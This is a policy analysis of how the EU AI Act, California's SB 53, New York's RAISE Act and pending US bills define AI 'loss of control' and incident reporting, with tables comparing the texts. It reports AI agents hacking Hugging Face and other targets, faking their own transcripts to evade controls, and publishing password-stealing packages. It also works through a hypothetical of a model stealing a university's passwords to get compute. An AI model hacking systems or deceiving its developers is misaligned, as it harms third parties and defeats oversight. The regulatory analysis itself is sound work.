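Public enthusiasm matters less for an issue that decides few people's votes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mainly determine the outcome. Schiff mentions an older term, "board room politics", for officials and industry settling complex questions that most citizens ignore. In a survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The catastrophic risk framing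 did well under these conditions because its advocates included famous scientists and people who could design tests. Experts drafted the EU's Code, and an expert report gave Governor Newsom grounds to sign SB 53.

A law also needs less public pressure if it affects few companies, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models do. Sponsors of a rule on hiring software face far more opponents and probably need an organised public to win. The sponsors of SB 53 could manage with experts, a governor looking for a compromise and voters who did not object.

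Voters did not object, because supporting a rule is much easier than campaigning for one. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which combines five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China, shows a similar pattern for extinction from any cause. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, although the median American put the chance of it at only 5 percent this century. They thought extinction would have to be more likely before preventing it should be society's top priority.

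Legislators can still choose a weak rule despite such broad support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies that differ in several features. Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety to innovation more strongly as the goal of regulation. Their fears had less effect on whether they wanted government rules or self-regulation by companies, and on whether they wanted national or international rules. If this holds generally, frightening people about AI increases support for safety as a goal more than support for government enforcement, and a politician could satisfy some of that demand with a voluntary accord.

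It may also help explain what happened to SB 53. Legislators could introduce a bill on catastrophic risk without a mass movement behind it, but when industry objected to audits and large penalties, few voters were likely to notice that those provisions had been removed.

A framing that mobilises people doesn't always produce a law. The message about jobs did best in the American message test, yet neither the EU's AI Act nor the Colorado, California and New York laws on high-risk and frontier AI stop an employer from replacing staff with software. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the threat AI posed to their jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Entman's terms, the framing has a problem and victims but no agreed remedy, so legislators have little to draft.

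Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms and direct public anger towards general remedies that could also help prevent catastrophes, such as testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They warn that the effort might end with age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. So far, legislation has mostly gone no further than that, as Colorado's chatbot law and the EU's nudifier ban show.

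The strategy has worked better for building alliances. Children's advocacy groups backed both SB 53 and the September 2026 letter to the Senate. They have members who already know how to pressure legislators, which AI-safety organisations mostly lack. But a group that cares most about chatbots might accept preemption in exchange for child-safety rules, as industry lobbyists hoped in the spring of 2026, even if the deal wiped out the state laws on catastrophic risk.

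## How laws and bills define loss of control, and what each definition misses

The definitions in a law on catastrophic risk determine which events a company must prevent or report. Several American laws and bills use the phrase "loss of control" without explaining it. The wording matters most for models that a company uses only internally. One such model, an OpenAI prototype, was the main attacker in the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face.

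### The wording

The EU's wording on loss of control is in the Code of Practice and in recital 110 of the AI Act, which rights groups cited in their dispute over the Code. In the United States, most later texts build on *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, copies California's definition of an incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan published on her website, keeps the phrase "loss of control" but drops the requirement that someone be hurt. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has its own definition. When Rep. Sara Jacobs and two colleagues announced the SAFE AI Act in November, they promised a power to stop dangerous models but did not define loss of control.

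| Text | Wording | What triggers a duty | Duty | Evidence from the developer | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 110 and Article 55 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market; a serious incident | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | Evaluations, adversarial tests, incident records | The article is; the recital only guides its interpretation |
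| Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Preparing a model for the market; a serious incident | Assess the risk against the company's own criteria; report incidents | Scenarios, test results, a risk estimate | No, companies choose whether to sign |
| SB 53 | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Having a frontier model; an injury | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report within 15 days | Summaries of risk assessments; a short description of the incident | Yes |
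| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but report within 72 hours | Same as SB 53, plus anything the new state office requires | From 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Loss of control of such model" | Having a frontier model; the loss of control itself | Follow a framework; report within 72 hours | A yearly audit; for the largest companies, a verifier's assessment at least every six months | No, a bill |
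| Shutdown bill | "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" | Selling access to a costly model; a model pursuing such a goal outside structured testing | Be able to shut the model down; report within 15 days; obey emergency orders | An incident report; after an order, preserved weights and logs | No, a bill |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | A planned release | Get approval first | Independent verifiers' findings | No, a bill |
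| SAFE AI Act | No definition announced; emergency power covers "a serious and immediate danger" | Planned internal use or release; an incident | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; admit government evaluators | Access for the evaluators' tests | No, a draft |

The Code defines loss of control in terms of abilities that people may lose, such as directing a model reliably or shutting it down. This suits a risk assessment, because testers can check whether a model resists correction, but it is less helpful after an incident. If a model misbehaves for a week and staff can still switch it off, they have kept the ability to shut it down but arguably lost the ability to direct it reliably.

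SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act treat loss of control as an event, but none defines it. A company could argue that it never lost control of a model it eventually switched off, and a regulator who disagreed would find little in the text to support their view.

The shutdown bill's standard is whether a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This is probably both too broad and too narrow. It covers a coding assistant that learns to fake passing results, though few people would want Homeland Security involved. It could also miss serious cases. In July, OpenAI ran a test that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, Roll Call reported. A model that attacks the wrong company during such a test may be pursuing exactly the goal it was given, but by means that nobody intended. The bill lists clearer examples, such as a model that changes its own safety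 restrictions, but they only illustrate the standard.

### An unreleased model breaks into a university

Suppose a large AI company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has no plans to release it. Researchers tell the model to finish a set of experiments by Friday. It runs short of computing power, finds a university's passwords online and uses the university's servers for three days, until an engineer notices and shuts the model down. The university loses $200,000 worth of computing time, but nobody is injured. The company sells other models in Europe and the United States, so all of these texts could in principle apply to it.

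| Text | Prevention | Report | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Required if the Act covers unreleased models, which is uncertain | Not on the definition's literal wording; probably yes on the Commission's reading, if the Act covers the model | The Commission can order a recall, which does little when a model has no outside users |
| Code of Practice | Signatories must reduce the risk to a level they have called acceptable, with the same uncertainty about unreleased models | Probably yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No power of its own |
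| SB 53 | Only what the company's own framework promises | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Only what the company's own framework promises | No, unless the new office asks for more | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Framework must meet federal minimum requirements; a verifier checks precautions at the largest companies | Yes, within 72 hours | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown bill | The company must be able to shut the model down | Yes, within 15 days, if the model's goal counts as unintended | Yes, on the same condition |
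| MONITOR Act | No, because approval concerns release | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model before internal use | Probably, depending on the final definition | Only if the danger is serious and immediate |

California already has a binding law on loss of control, and New York's takes effect in January, but neither would require the company to tell anyone about the break-in. The measures that would clearly do more are still bills.

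### Rules that begin with a sale or release

Product-safety law usually starts to apply when a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act follows that pattern. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes it as uncertain whether the Act reaches models that are still in development or that only employees use. It notes that some lawyers think the duties apply throughout development if a company plans to sell the model in the EU, although regulators can't enforce them until the company starts selling it there. That reading would cover most unreleased models, but not those that a company never intends to sell.

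This problem didn't arise in the July hack, partly by luck. OpenAI's prototype did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute argues that Sol's role brought the whole incident under the Act, including what the prototype did. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it would have had a better excuse not to if an internal model had acted alone.

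SB 53 handles internal use somewhat better, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must also report regularly on internal use, but the law doesn't specify how thorough the underlying assessments must be, so a company can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

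The shutdown bill covers a company only if it offers outsiders access to a model that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A covered company's duties seem to extend to its other expensive models, including internal ones, though the bill doesn't say so explicitly. A company that trained a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt. This matters if companies decide their best models are too valuable to sell and use them to build better ones instead.

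The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this gap by expressly applying the verifier's work to internal use. The September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. The letter stated that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

### Rules that wait for a victim

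SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control each count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government stole the weights of California's most capable model and no one was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

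The damage must also come from a single incident. Ten thousand break-ins like the one at the university would cost $2 billion, but none would come close to the threshold. This weakness is realistic because the incidents of 2026 were numerous and individually small. For example, Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May.

The fourth kind of incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, as long as its behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Some agents faked their own transcripts during the July hack, so it arguably qualified. But a developer can't confidently judge whether catastrophic risk has increased, and has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't. The Institute thinks the hack probably fell outside SB 53.

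The EU sets a lower threshold for harm, but its categories fit software badly. An incident is "serious" under the AI Act if it leads to any of the following:

1. Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.
3. Someone breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

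Only the harm to property could plausibly cover the break-in at the university, and EU lawyers seem to understand "property" here as physical objects. California and New York also count intangible property, so a hack that destroyed $2 billion worth of data would count under California law but might not under EU law. A single death that a model caused indirectly would count under EU law whether or not anyone had lost control of the model.

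The FRONTIER Act's July text removes the harm requirement for reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft had also done this but left out models that deceive their developers. The July text put deception back. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. It also points out that the government could still act only on large events. A suspension requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill measures catastrophe by the same 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic has proposed a federal law with that threshold too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

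A high threshold makes more sense for a shutdown than for a report. Switching off a widely used model could interrupt hospitals and payment systems, so officials should need a strong reason to order it. A report takes the company a few hours and places no burden on the public.

### Incidents inside tests

Lawmakers wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems with a particular purpose, such as hiring software, and did not write a new one when they added rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* reflects that original focus, since it explains how to report incidents involving high-risk systems.

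The Commission has tried to repair the definition through guidelines that include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure. One example is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code uses similar language and covers breaches that a model led to indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces the rules for models, so a company that ignores its interpretation takes a considerable risk.

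Companies may still prefer the narrower reading. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian health portal.

American drafters created a different problem by exempting tests. The shutdown bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The purpose is sensible, since a company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour shouldn't have to file an incident report every time it finds some. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. A company would instead rely on "other structured testing",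 which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments.

The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind, since the bill's text is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack. A narrower exemption could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. That would protect honest testing and still count an escape as loss of control.

### What should count as an incident

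Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident, one that covers loss of control like the July hack. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of events that an outsider could recognise:

- Someone gains access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them without permission.
- A model gets around its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on its own.
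- Critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted.

Each would be reportable whether or not it caused harm. The company in the hypothetical would have to report the break-in on two of these grounds, and nobody would have to decide what the model's goal was or how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. The Institute would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's prototype took more than 10^26 operations to train. More efficient training will also let smaller models do what only the largest can do now.

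A clearer definition would still leave California with very little information. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The state can't use SB 53 to demand logs or a technical investigation. The Institute recommends giving the Office of Emergency Services power to compel records and testimony, and requiring companies to keep evidence for five years. It also wants companies to have reasonable ways of detecting incidents, since they could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

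The most serious objection to requiring companies to report every case of a model getting around a control is that a small state office could easily miss the important ones among so many. Axios reported in the autumn that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something problematic. Attacks on someone else's computers are rarer and easier to recognise, so companies could report those immediately and the rest as quarterly totals.

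Khan raises a related doubt in a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents were serious enough to report. Governments have little experience with incident reporting for AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

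Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. This is a bigger problem for duties to prevent it than for duties to report it. A verifier needs some way to measure the risk to decide whether a company's precautions are adequate, but doesn't need one to confirm that a break-in happened, because the university's access logs would show it.

Companies might report more if reporting carried less risk. Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute suggests also protecting reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation does for people who report safety problems. In the hypothetical, this would encourage the company to report, but the university would reasonably object if the protection also blocked a claim for its $200,000.

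### Four legal routes

Lawmakers can treat catastrophic risk as a separate legal category, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. Of the four routes, only this one makes a model's evasion of control a legal matter in itself, before anyone has suffered a loss. It can require a company to plan for the danger while a model is still internal, and it concentrates the work on a few companies that can afford it. But the category depends on thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that current US bills set theirs at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so losses of control that do less harm fall outside the definition. The US texts also leave out violations of rights, which the EU includes in systemic risk.

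Product-safety duties and liability start from what people ordinarily expect of a careful company. The Senate talks on a duty of care took this approach, but they had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Liability can work without a new regulator. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took care. Legislators who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on this, because the amount a company pays depends on the harm that occurs, not on a forecast. In New Jersey, Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy has introduced a bill that would let the attorney general seek penalties and damages when a developer's AI commits what would be a crime. The law professor Gabriel Weil has helped design bills in New York and Rhode Island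 that would hold the developer responsible for an AI's conduct if no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent.

The university could sue under such a law, but $200,000 would hardly change the behaviour of a company with billions in revenue. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and many of those with a claim would be dead. Liability is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes, unless courts can award large punitive damages for near misses. Under existing computer-crime law, prosecutors would have to show criminal intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when a model chooses the target. The Institute wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly let their agents break into computers.

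National-security powers can be used without a new statute, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls took two Anthropic models offline. Security agencies can also see classified intelligence and act within days, which might be decisive if a model were spreading across networks. But the June controls concerned misuse by people, and export controls don't require a company to tell the government that it is losing control of a model it keeps in-house.

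The government can also turn these powers against a company's own safety rules. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 law that Congress passed amid fears about Russian and Chinese suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, although it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and the company has asked for a rehearing. The government could use a vague security power over "dangerous" models in a similar way. Congress could reduce this danger by defining the emergency precisely. One attempt is the Energy Department testing bill, which, according to Biometric Update, covers loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior" alongside serious erosions of civil liberties.

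Rights law gives the people affected a claim of their own, even without a catastrophe. If the model had copied students' medical records from the university's servers, privacy law could apply even though nobody was injured and the model had never been for sale. The infringement might also make the incident "serious" under the AI Act. Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind. For example, OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and the Australian portal they broke into belonged to the public health insurance system. But the model in the hypothetical took only computing time, without violating anyone's privacy or treating anyone unequally. Rights law is of little use when a model has escaped its developer's control but has not yet wronged an identifiable person.
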